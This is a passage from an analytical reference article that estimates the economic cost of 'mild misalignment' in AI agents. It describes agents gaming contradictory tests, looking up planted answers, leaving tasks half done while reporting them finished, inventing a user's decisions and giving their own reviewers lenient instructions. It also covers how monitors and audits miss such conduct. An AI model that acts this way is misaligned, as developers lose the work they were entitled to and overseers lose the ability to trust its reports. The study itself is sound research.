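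Misunderstanding is an unlikely cause, because every agent received the same written demand for reusable parts. Lack of skill is also unlikely for Claude, which scored 222 in four runs with all four parts of the library in use. GPT's results are less clear, because its only run with test access and a real library scored 161. It may have been unable to both score well and write reusable parts, and chosen the one that the tests measured.

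Proxy-seeking fits the results best. Access to the tests improved the behaviour they measured and drew work away from the library, as multitask theory would predict. Claude also neglected smaller tasks, writing no test files of its own when it had access to the tests, compared with 10 or 11 in each run without them.

The agents' final reports concealed the problem. In one run, GPT reported a finished set of table components and 222 passed tests, but its program was a single 1,758-line file with no library. Ma and colleagues aren't sure whether this was dishonesty or a failure to see what was missing. Their study covers only two models and one task, so it shows that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

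### Tasks that honest work cannot pass

*ImpossibleBench* made cheating easier to identify by altering tests to contradict the written specification. For example, an agent asked to write a function that recognises prime numbers might face a test that requires the function to reject 7. Correct code fails that test, so any pass means the agent has broken the specification. Even under a strict prompt, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on real software projects with one altered answer. It passed 2.9% of short programming puzzles altered in the same way.

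GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with contradictory tests under a loose prompt, and on 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. This suggests that many agents were unsure which instruction to follow. On the software projects, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. AI monitors that read the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the projects.

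Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar test with newer models and 20 easy tasks, each with four correct tests and one contradictory test. They told the agents to follow the specification, but also that a task was accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 69% and 65%.

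The reasoning of those three models showed that they noticed the conflict 95% of the time. Adding one sentence, which said that the specification takes priority, eliminated cheating in all 280 further attempts, including those by the three models. They had apparently understood the contradiction but resolved it the wrong way. An honest contractor might do the same with contradictory orders, but would tell the customer. The models clearly disclosed the conflict only 27% of the time, and their failure to do so more often is better evidence of mild misalignment than the code itself.

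Telling the agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file had no reliable effect. Restaurant servers, by contrast, stole less once their managers could detect theft. An agent that believes it is following orders has no reason to act differently when told of an audit, so this result also counts against ordinary shirking.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to contradictory tests in *CheatBench* because an agent may reasonably repair a broken task and say so. They used tasks that seem possible, made clear that they expected honest work, and left a clue to a planted answer. In one task, an agent had to work out where a photograph was taken, and a nearby file held the coordinates. Overall cheating scores for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. But even Opus 5.5, which never cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment, scored 62% in mathematical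 research, where the planted answer was a proof. A model's behavior on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its behavior on another.

Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. In one protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 failed seven checks and went looking for a colleague's designs. It wrote that using them would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened the file in its next step, so misunderstanding cannot explain its behavior. The agent turned to the proxy after honest work had failed, which shows that one episode can involve both lack of skill and proxy-seeking.

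More skill does not necessarily help. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, with internet access and an explicit ban on cheating. A panel of AI judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original code, but only 1% for the weaker GPT-5 mini. In SpecBench, by contrast, the weaker models had larger gaps. The results probably differ because a SpecBench gap consists mostly of work the agent failed to do well, whereas looking up forbidden code takes some resourcefulness.

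### A shopping agent that knows its user's wealth

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied a task with no test for agents to game. In 325,000 trials, 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or PhD programmes from fixed lists of 200. The agents could consult the profile or emails of one of 32 invented users, and richer and poorer users made identical requests. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to richer users. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest overall effect. When it could consult the full profile, the options it recommended to richer users cost $198 more for flights and $284 a month more for insurance than those it recommended to poorer users.

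Recommending more expensive flights to richer users could be good service, since a richer traveller may want a better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that the difference alone doesn't show harm. Trials in which the user asked for the cheapest flight are more revealing. In these, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to richer users and $128 to poorer ones, a $208 difference. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the difference was about $20. Setting a maximum price in dollars almost removed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

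Gemini recommended cheap flights to poorer users, so it was able to find them, and finding them for richer users would have taken no extra effort. Lack of skill therefore can't explain its choices, and shirking is an implausible explanation. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the agents took "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone with the user's income, and the effect of the price limit supports this. The agents seldom mentioned that they had passed over a cheaper flight, so users would have had little chance to correct them.

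### Why a benchmark gap is not a loss in money

Suppose a firm commissions a database worth $10,000, and the agent's version passes every visible test but fails 35% of the hidden ones. The firm's loss depends on how the faults affect its work, and is not simply 35% of $10,000. If the firm never combines commands in the way the hidden tests do, it loses almost nothing. If an engineer spots the fault and repairs it for $800, the loss is $800 plus the delay. If the database silently corrupts a year of invoices, the loss could far exceed $10,000.

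Test designers also choose cases that expose failure, regardless of how often users encounter them. GPT-5's 76% cheating rate applies only to tasks with a contradictory test. If one real task in 200 had such a test, cheating at the same rate would affect about 0.4% of tasks. Phan and colleagues count attempts to cheat even when they fail, so their scores don't measure the damage done.

An agency cost is measured against what a faithful agent of equal ability would have achieved. The gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't use that baseline, because the visible score doesn't show how such an agent would have done on the hidden tests. Claude's four complete libraries in Ma and colleagues' experiment come closer to that baseline, because they show what the same model could do under the same tests.

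Even the shopping results, which are in dollars, don't measure actual losses, because nobody bought a ticket and each figure is an average over five recommended flights. A traveller who asked for the cheapest flight would probably pick the cheapest of the five, and could pay much less than the average.

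## Records of AI agents falling short in real use

Unlike benchmarks, records of real work can show how often ordinary users run into such failures. However, nobody controls the conditions, and the cause of a failure is harder to identify. The most detailed records come from programming, because coding tools can save what the developer asked for, what the agent did and what it reported.

### One researcher's experience with Claude

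Ryan Greenblatt wrote *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* for Redwood Research in April 2026, based mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. His workload was unusual in that he often gave agents very hard tasks whose results were difficult to check, and left them to run for long periods under a program that split up the work and launched more agents. He expected developers who work closely with an agent on ordinary software to see far fewer problems.

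In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could do other work while waiting and users could interrupt it. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add the interruption feature or test the new code. The existing tests still passed, because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model presented the old functions as a deliberate choice to keep the program compatible with earlier code. When he told it to remove them, it again did only part of the job and didn't say so.

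Greenblatt thought this case involved both misalignment and lack of ability, though lack of ability doesn't explain the misleading report.

Greenblatt also saw agents take shortcuts without disclosing them. On some types of very hard tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time, though he wasn't sure how widely this applied. In one project, several agents tried different ways to raise a score, and one blatantly cheated. He asked another agent to merge the attempts and describe how they differed. Its summary did not flag the cheating, so he wasted time having it combine and tune methods that included a worthless one. When he asked about that method, the agent immediately told him it was a cheat.

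Redwood Research found that having a second AI agent review the first one's work gives a reasonable picture in straightforward cases but is often too generous in harder ones. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews. Misleading write-ups also persuaded reviewers, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs with cheating looked better but achieved less, so a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. Greenblatt's reviewers relied partly on the agent's own account, unlike the weak monitor in Bergemann and colleagues' model, which could detect the agent's bias.

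Getting complete work out of the agents took a lot of effort. Greenblatt wrote a checklist for them to follow before stopping, and a program that let an agent stop only after it typed that the whole task was done. Agents sometimes typed this when it was false. They also cited time limits that did not exist. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good, because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. Measures designed for particular problems solved about 80% of one and 50% of another.

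These are one expert's impressions, with no count of how many tasks went well. They also don't allow a clean comparison of the two models. Opus 4.6 left work badly unfinished less often than Opus 4.5, probably because it can take in about five times as much text at once. It also cheated more, but Greenblatt had begun to give it tasks that make cheating more likely.

Readers of Redwood Research's essay described similar behaviour in their own work. One said that Opus 4.6 broke a test several times a week and then claimed, almost always without checking, that the test had already been failing. Another, who runs a software security company, found that agents listed harmless features as security problems when they had no real flaw to report. People with complaints are more likely to comment, so these accounts show only that other people besides Greenblatt have seen such behaviour.

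### The replies and the forecasts

A commenter who works at an AI laboratory accepted that the behaviour was more common than they had realised, but thought Greenblatt's way of using the models was more likely than most to produce it. The commenter also argued that current models lacked worse faults that had once seemed plausible at this level of ability, such as seeking power or strategically undermining oversight. In the commenter's view, the misrepresentations come from simple habits learned in training, are easier to detect than a strategy would be, and mostly just make the models less useful.

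Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including that mild misalignment exists, but was less reassured by the lack of anything worse. He had put the chance of scheming in models this capable at about 2%, so he learned little from its apparent absence. He was surprised that companies deployed models that obviously gamed their tasks, because he had expected them to train this away first. Another commenter thought developers were making progress on visible misalignment, but more slowly than people were extending AI to high-stakes work.

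Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both forecasts assume tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work whose quality even human experts disagree about.

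The year ends in April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. Opus 4.7 came out days after the essay, and one user confirmed that it was better at finishing whole tasks. The same user had heard from a supplier of training tasks that Anthropic had already issued rules against some of these behaviours.

Evidence on overselling in later models is thinner. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of what Anthropic published about testing those models, Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in automated alignment tests but slightly worse than Opus 5. Anthropic reported "no new concerning alignment properties" in Opus 5, but that judgement is about overall risk, and a model that exaggerates its results could still receive it. In Phan and colleagues' tests, the later Opus 5.5 cheated least overall but still cheated often in mathematical research. This fits Greenblatt's expectation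 that improvement would be uneven.

Results on a fixed set of tasks can also exaggerate progress. A task at the limit of Opus 4.5's ability may be easy enough for a later model to finish without cutting corners. Testing the forecasts properly requires new tasks that are as hard for later models as the old ones were for Opus 4.5.

### The failures that developers correct

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. About 14,800 came from developers who saved their conversations with a tool called SpecStory and then published them. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from developers who agreed to public logging.

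The researchers counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session and listed these failures with quotations. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each claim and discarded almost half of the list, leaving 16,118 failures. Two human experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

An episode could fall into more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

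| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Turned a small database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Said an upload had succeeded when it had failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Broke a feature that had worked before |
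| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 12% | Blamed stored files for a fault in one source file |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | Changed code when asked only to explain it |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 3% | Used the wrong file path |

The table lists what annoys developers, and only part of that is agency cost. Broken instructions and false reports are the closest to mild misalignment, but even these categories include honest failures. An agent that says a broken button works may believe it does. GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause of about half of the false reports. Developers were partly responsible for many misreadings, since 44% of them followed an instruction that left out something important.

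In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust. Another 8.4% caused easily reversible damage to the software or its surroundings. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, as when an agent deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history. These figures are approximate, since GPT-5.4 matched the experts' agreed severity rating only 64% of the time, and the experts initially agreed on only 71% of cases.

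The damage was also small partly because developers were watching. Tang and colleagues compared agents in a code editor, where developers usually supervise closely, with agents on the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks. The command-line agents had fewer episodes per developer message (0.05 against 0.13), but each message probably covered more work. When they did cause damage, it reached the wider project in 31% of cases, against 13% for editor agents, and outside systems in 8%, against 2%. The two groups also differed in which agents developers used and what they asked for, so supervision may not explain the whole difference.

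Failures per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better models may be part of the reason, but command-line sessions, which have a lower failure rate, also became more common. Over the same period, violated instructions and false reports grew as a share of all episodes, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. Because the overall failure rate fell, false reports could have grown as a share even while becoming less frequent.

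Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes its tests, whereas it is harder to measure whether an agent follows a developer's particular wishes and reports its results honestly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts the same pattern.

Failures also tended to recur in consecutive sessions. After a session with at least one failure that the developer noticed and objected to, the next session on the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Some projects are harder than others, which would produce this pattern even if nothing carried over between sessions. The two rates imply that about 41% of sessions contained such a failure.

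### Severe overselling

A judge that reads the whole log can find false reports that the developer never challenged. Researchers tried this on 8,600 coding sessions from SWE-chat and their own work. Claude Opus 5 compared what each agent told its user with what the log showed. It counted a claim as overselling if it would mislead a reasonable user and the agent had the information to report accurately. A case was severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going into live use. GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for an innocent explanation of each severe case.

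Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. In one, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each question and recorded them as the user's own in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user noticed only because they couldn't remember being asked anything. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as verified although it could not log in to see the page.

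Tang and colleagues' sessions had roughly 18 episodes of false reporting per 100, about ten times the 1.8% figure. The two figures are compatible because they count different things. The higher one includes sincere mistakes and trivial matters, and can count several episodes from one session, while the lower one includes only cases with strong evidence of something serious. Neither directly estimates how often an agent misleads its user in a way that matters, and the true rate could be well above 1.8%.

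The agreement between the two studies is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data, because both drew on SWE-chat. Claude models produced about 95% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues had labels for, so neither study provides much evidence about how other companies' models compare.

### What the logs miss

Tang and colleagues' method relies on developers objecting in the conversation, so it misses overselling when the developer believes the false report. It also misses small faults that developers fix themselves without comment. Developers are more likely to notice and respond when an agent breaks their instructions, which may partly explain why broken instructions rank first in the table.

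The full-log method does not depend on anyone objecting, but its judges struggled with omissions, such as an agent calling its work ready without mentioning that it never ran a review. Proving that something did not happen means checking the entire log. The researchers did not try to measure laziness for the same reason. These records therefore cover shirking, the behaviour economists have studied most, less than any other.

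Judge models can also produce false positives. In Tang and colleagues' first pass, GPT-5.4 sometimes flagged conduct as a failure even though the developer had accepted it. The second pass removed most of these errors but may also have discarded some real failures. Two people reread 30 sessions to look for missed failures and rated the process's completeness at 1.77 out of 2 on average, so it seems to have caught most of the failures that developers objected to.

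Recorded failure rates depend on who uses the agents as well as who judges them. Developers who publish their logs are likely to be early adopters, and the logs include little work done inside companies. Heavy users tend to give agents longer and harder jobs, where Greenblatt saw the most trouble. Strict users can also raise the count by setting more rules for agents to break. In the 8,600 sessions, almost half of the severe cases in which an agent weakened checks on its own work came from a single user, possibly because that user's instructions included detailed rules for reviewing code. An average across sessions can therefore misrepresent what a typical user experiences.

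### The cost of checking and correcting

Most of the losses in these logs are of the developer's time. The studies of installers and restaurants measured output that employers had been losing without knowing it, whereas conversation logs record problems that the principal caught and had to deal with. The logs are therefore more informative about what Jensen and Meckling call monitoring cost than about residual loss.

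If each failure took one message to correct, about 13% of the messages from developers working in an editor were corrections, compared with about 5% for those on the command line. These shares are a rough measure of the burden on developers. They would be higher if they counted the repeated objections that some failures needed, and lower if some messages dealt with two failures at once.

Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SWE-chat in which Baumann and colleagues reported much more friction. Developers pushed back in 41% of turns and interrupted the agent in 5%. Much of this pushback probably isn't a response to misalignment. Developers often decide what they want only after seeing a first attempt, and a good human programmer would also hear "make it smaller" or "try the other layout".

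Baumann and colleagues also found that only 44% of the code written by agents survived into the final version the developer saved. The discarded code isn't necessarily wasted work, since programmers discard drafts too, and replacing a draft takes little effort when an agent writes the replacement. More effort is lost when a developer has already read the discarded code or built something on top of it.

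Agents rarely correct their mistakes without prompting. Only 9% of episodes in the logs have a clear resolution, because developers tend to report failures and say nothing when a fix works. In 3% of those resolved episodes the agent corrected itself unprompted, in 91% it did so after the developer objected, and in the rest the developer took over. The true share of takeovers is probably higher, since a developer who gives up on the agent may close the conversation. Unprompted self-correction is also likely to be undercounted, because the sample excludes mistakes that an agent fixes before anyone complains.

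None of these figures measures developers' time. A correction may take ten seconds to type, or it may follow an afternoon spent looking for the fault. The logs also leave out the time developers spend reading work that turns out to be fine, which could take more time than anything else. If one report in ten is false and each takes ten minutes to check, a developer who can't tell which one is false has to spend 100 minutes checking all ten, including 90 minutes on accurate reports.

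## Estimating how much value mild misalignment drains

Whether a developer should spend those 100 minutes checking ten reports depends on what a false report would cost. At $120 an hour, each ten-minute check costs $20, so checking all ten costs $200. If one report in ten is false and every check is reliable, checking is worthwhile when missing a false report would cost more than $200. The estimate below applies the same reasoning to everything an organisation delegates to AI agents. The arithmetic is this reference's own, and several inputs are assumptions.

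### When an audit pays

The estimate needs four quantities for each task:

- π, the chance that the agent's misalignment causes a shortfall
- L, what the shortfall costs the principal if nobody repairs it
- c, the cost of an audit
- d, the chance that an audit catches and repairs the shortfall

Without an audit, the principal loses πL on average. With one, the principal pays c and still loses (1 − d)πL, because some shortfalls slip through. The audit therefore pays when

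dπL > c, which is the same as πL > c/d

Suppose an audit takes half an hour, costs $60 and catches 60% of shortfalls, and that 6% of tasks have a shortfall. Then c/d, the cost of an audit divided by its detection rate, is $100.

| Cost of a shortfall (L) | Average cost without an audit | Average cost with an audit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $30 | $72 | Skip the audit |
| $1,667 | $100 | $100 | Either |
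| $5,000 | $300 | $180 | Audit |
| $50,000 | $3,000 | $1,260 | Audit |

A principal who knows all four quantities leaves a task unaudited only if its expected loss is $100 or less. This limits the loss per task but not the total, since losses on a million unaudited tasks could still add up to $100 million.

The limit also doesn't cover the tasks the principal audits. The $50,000 task still has an expected loss of $1,200 after its audit. If each additional auditor would catch 60% of what the earlier ones missed, a second, third and fourth audit are all worth buying. After four audits, the principal has spent $240 and the remaining expected loss is $77, so a fifth isn't worthwhile. With independent auditors, the expected loss left on any task would be at most c/d, but in practice a second auditor often overlooks the same things as the first.

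### When the principal's estimates are wrong

A principal has to decide using its own estimates of π and L. If the true π is five times the estimate and the true L is four times the estimate, a task that seems to risk $100 actually risks $2,000. The loss can then reach 20 times the limit of c/d.

Such errors are more likely to be underestimates than overestimates. When an agent skips a check and reports success, it causes a loss and also lowers the principal's estimate of π. A principal that audits only suspicious work also misses the shortfalls in work that looked fine.

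Random audits help, but a firm needs many of them. If it audits 300 randomly chosen tasks and finds no shortfalls, it can be about 95% confident that audits would find shortfalls in no more than 1% of tasks. Since audits catch only 60% of shortfalls, the true rate could still be 1.7%. At that rate, the firm should keep auditing any task where a shortfall would cost more than $6,000.

L is harder to estimate because a few disasters can dominate the average. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, 0.07% of the failures did damage that was hard to reverse. If each of those cost $1 million, they would add $700 to the average cost of a failure. A firm that had recorded 200 failures would probably have seen no such failures, so its estimate would leave out that $700.

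### Three cases for one organisation

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. An organisation with 100 such people, each working 250 days a year, would use $60 million of AI a year. Suppose each person delegates 10 tasks a day at $240 each, which makes 250,000 tasks a year. Assume also that nine in ten are routine and the rest are high-stakes tasks that later work depends on, where a shortfall costs ten times as much.

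| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shortfall (π) | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Cost of a shortfall, routine task (L) | $80 | $240 | $720 |
| Cost of a shortfall, high-stakes task (L) | $800 | $2,400 | $7,200 |
| Cost of an audit (c) | $30 | $60 | $120 |
| Chance that an audit works (d) | 90% | 60% | 40% |

The low and high values of π are roughly the rates of severe overselling and of all false reporting in the coding logs. Using these rates treats a task as equivalent to a session. The middle value is three times the low one and a third of the high one. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives a similar range of 1% to 7% for the share of AI capacity that agents divert, but those figures are guesses by AI models.

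The middle value of L assumes that a shortfall on a routine task wastes the task's full price. The audit costs, the share of high-stakes tasks and the values of d are also assumptions, though the values of d are similar to the rates at which AI monitors caught cheating in *ImpossibleBench*.

| Result per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks worth auditing | None | High-stakes | High-stakes |
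| Cost of audits | $0 | $1.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Loss that audits miss | $0 | $1.4 million | $19.4 million |
| Loss on unaudited tasks | $0.8 million | $3.2 million | $29.2 million |
| Agency cost | $0.8 million | $6.2 million | $51.6 million |
| Share of AI spending | 1.3% | 10.3% | 86% |

In the middle case, more than half of the agency cost comes from routine tasks that the firm is right not to audit. Each has an expected loss of only $14, but there are 225,000 of them. Auditing the high-stakes tasks saves the firm $660,000 a year, about a tenth of what it would lose without any audits.

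The high case is close to a worst case, because it combines every pessimistic input. The 18% figure includes trivial and sincere misstatements, which are unlikely to cost $720 each. A firm that lost 86 cents for every dollar it spent on AI would also delegate less to it, unless the work was worth far more than the firm paid for it.

The middle result falls within the 2% to 18% range for human workers in ordinary firms, but this is weak support for it because a different guess about L would have moved it outside that range.

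### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time and keeping the others at their middle values shows how much each affects the result.

| Input changed | Agency cost with the low-case value | Agency cost with the high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shortfall (π) | 3.8% | 25.9% |
| Cost of a shortfall (L) | 3.8% | 25.9% |
| Cost of an audit (c) | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| Chance that an audit works (d) | 8.5% | 11.4% |

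Changing π or L by a factor of three in either direction has the same effect on the estimate, because only their product enters the calculation. In practice L is more uncertain, because researchers have measured something close to π in thousands of sessions but have no comparable data on what a shortfall costs. A study that followed a few hundred faulty pieces of agent work and recorded their eventual cost would narrow the estimate more than another benchmark of cheating rates.

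If an audit cost $6 instead of $60, the firm would check every task, but the agency cost would fall only from 10.3% to 7.1%. Most of the remaining cost comes from shortfalls that the audits miss. If the $6 audits caught 90% of shortfalls, the agency cost would fall to 3.6%.

### Keeping inability out of the total

Counting every failure as misalignment would make the estimate several times too high. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models. If the other 54% of research tasks all counted as misaligned shortfalls, the middle case would rise from 10% to 66% of spending. Most of those failures probably reflect a lack of ability, so they don't belong in the agency cost.

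Audits complicate the separation because they also catch honest mistakes. Suppose the agents in the middle case also make unnoticed honest mistakes in 10% of tasks, and that these cost as much as misaligned shortfalls. The firm would then audit its high-stakes work even if the agents were perfectly aligned. The $1.5 million it spends on audits would no longer count as a cost of misalignment, and the agency cost would fall to $4.7 million, or 7.8% of AI spending.

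### A total for paid AI work

The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI gives a rough scale for the wider economy. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's at about $50 billion a year at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Both figures annualize recent sales. Their sum, $131 billion, is plausible given the $105 billion that You and Bye (2026) calculated for August in *An update on AI’s most important number*.

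| Case | Share of spending | Yearly agency cost on $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3% | $1.7 billion |
| Middle | 10.3% | $13 billion |
| High | 86% | $113 billion |

These totals assume that all the revenue pays for delegated tasks like those in the example. Much of it comes from people asking a chatbot questions and reading the answers themselves, which makes the totals too high. But the totals also leave out every other AI company.

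Price is also a poor measure of value. Suppose the work is worth three times what customers pay, and shortfalls cost three times as much. The loss in the middle case is then 26% of spending, or $34 billion, but less than 9% of the work's value. The dollar loss therefore depends heavily on how much customers gain from AI, while the loss as a share of the work's value changes little.

The two companies' combined revenue also rose 3.5-fold between the start of the year and late August (You and Bye). With growth like that, the agency cost could rise even as agents became better behaved. If revenue tripled and the loss rate halved, the yearly loss would still rise by 50%.

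### How the unaudited share may change

The firm in the middle case leaves 90% of its tasks unaudited. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people will be able to check a shrinking share of what agents do. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can.) In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on people:

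cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the verifier's wage, t is how long it takes to learn whether the result is right, and S is the verifier's experience. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, while it may take years to learn that an investment was bad. More experienced people can judge a result sooner, but their wages may rise faster than their speed.

A firm in this model uses an agent when that is cheaper than using a person, and verifies the work when verification costs less than a budget B. The audit rule sets B at dπL, the most an audit can be worth. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap can be misleading because people may be able to verify many tasks that agents can't yet do. If agents can do 40% of tasks and people can verify 60%, the gap is negative,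 but some of the agents' work may still go unchecked.

Their formula for the resulting loss avoids this problem:

leak = (1 − τ)(1 − s)A

A is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures alignment from 0 to 1. Suppose agents do 40% of all tasks, people can verify three-quarters of that work, and 1 − τ is 6%. People then can't verify 10% of all tasks, and the leak is 6% of that, or 0.6% of all tasks. If agents come to do 80% of tasks but people can verify only the same ones as before, the leak grows fivefold, to 3%.

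Catalini and colleagues give two reasons why verification may not keep up. Automating routine work removes the practice that turns junior staff into experts, so S eventually falls. Experts who correct an agent's work also produce training data that helps automate their own jobs. In the simpler version of their model, halving the time people spend practising eventually halves S, which doubles the cost of verification at a given wage.

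OpenAI's recent experience illustrates the pressure on human time for auditing. Its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. By mid-August the research organisation was recording 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In the worked example, a researcher delegates 10 tasks a day and spends half an hour auditing one of them. After two more doublings, the researcher would delegate 40 tasks a day. Half an hour would still cover only one, and auditing them all would take 20 hours a day.

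If the firm in the middle case quadrupled its AI use without adding any audits, its agency cost would rise only from 10.3% to 11.1% of spending, because audits were recovering little in the first place. The yearly loss would rise from $6.2 million to $26.7 million, almost entirely because the AI would be doing more work. A shortage of auditors does far more harm when individual tasks have high stakes. For the task with a $50,000 shortfall, going without an audit more than doubles the expected cost.

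Firms may also choose to verify too little. Catalini and colleagues point out that a firm can gain from unverified work while other people bear some of the risk. If a firm bears a quarter of the cost of a shortfall, it will skip audits unless the expected loss to everyone reaches 4c/d, or $400 a task in the example. It would stop auditing the high-stakes tasks in the middle case, where the expected loss is $144 but the firm's share is $36. Making firms liable for the full loss would give them a reason to audit these tasks again.

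AI systems could do the auditing instead, but Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Suppose the firm pays $6 for an AI audit of every task and believes the audits catch 90% of shortfalls, when they actually catch 30%. The firm would think its agency cost had fallen to 3.6%, but it would actually be 10.5%, slightly more than when people audited only the high-stakes work. Occasional human audits of tasks the AI checker has approved would expose the error.

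Catalini and colleagues do not estimate their model from data. The model assumes that unverified agent work adds nothing to useful output, even if the agents are perfectly aligned. This is too pessimistic for mild misalignment, because in the middle case here, 94% of unaudited tasks have no misaligned shortfall. In the model, better tools for observing agents would also make checking faster, and simulated practice could replace some of the experience that junior staff lose.

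### Small steady losses and rare total loss

The estimate so far covers losses that recur throughout the year. To compare them with a rare disaster, suppose an organisation expects a constant income V every year and discounts future income at rate r. That income is worth V/r today. Losing 2% of it every year forever costs 0.02V/r. A single 2% chance of permanently losing all of that income, starting now, also costs 0.02V/r on average. A risk-neutral principal, who cares only about the average, would be indifferent between the two at any discount rate.

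The equivalence holds only if the 2% chance arises once. If it arises every year, the expected loss at a 4% discount rate is a third of the total value. A permanent 2% drain is equivalent to a yearly risk of only 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,200.

Most people are risk-averse about losing everything, because losing a dollar hurts more when they have few left. Economists often represent this by measuring well-being as the logarithm of income. On that measure, a 2% chance of losing 99% of one's income is 4.6 times as bad as a certain loss of 2%, although the average loss is almost the same. As the possible loss approaches 100%, the harm grows without limit. Catalini and colleagues cite the economist Charles Jones's argument that, under standard assumptions about diminishing returns to income, even explosive growth can't compensate for a small chance of existential catastrophe. They note an exception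 if AI could greatly extend human life, because the benefit of extra years doesn't diminish in the same way.

Even a risk-neutral principal has reason to prefer a steady 2% drain on value to a 2% chance of losing everything, because a drain can be stopped but a total loss can't be reversed. A firm that discovers a drain can retrain the agent or stop using it. If it does so after five years, it loses only about 0.4% of the total value at a 4% discount rate. The drain and the gamble have the same expected loss only if nobody ever fixes the drain, so equating them overstates the loss from any drain that people can find and repair.

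Principals can also learn from frequent losses. A firm with 250,000 tasks a year can estimate its shortfall rate from a sample, but it can learn little about the risk of a rare disaster from not having had one. The chance of a century without a disaster is 92% if the yearly risk is 0.08%, and still about 44% if the risk is ten times as large. A principal could therefore be wrong about the risk by a factor of ten and have no record that would reveal the mistake.

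Insurance works for small losses that hit different firms at different times, because the firms without losses pay for those with them, but it fails if the same event ruins them all. A firm's own accounts also understate such an event, because the firm can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does to others.

Some adjustments make the drain more important relative to the rare loss. The calculation above treats the drain as a fixed share of income, but misaligned agents that do poor research could slow growth as well. Suppose income grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Slowing growth to 1.9% would reduce the total discounted value of income by 4.8%, more than twice the fixed 2% drain, and a slowdown of a tenth of a percentage point would be very hard to notice.

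## How losses add up across teams and layers of agents

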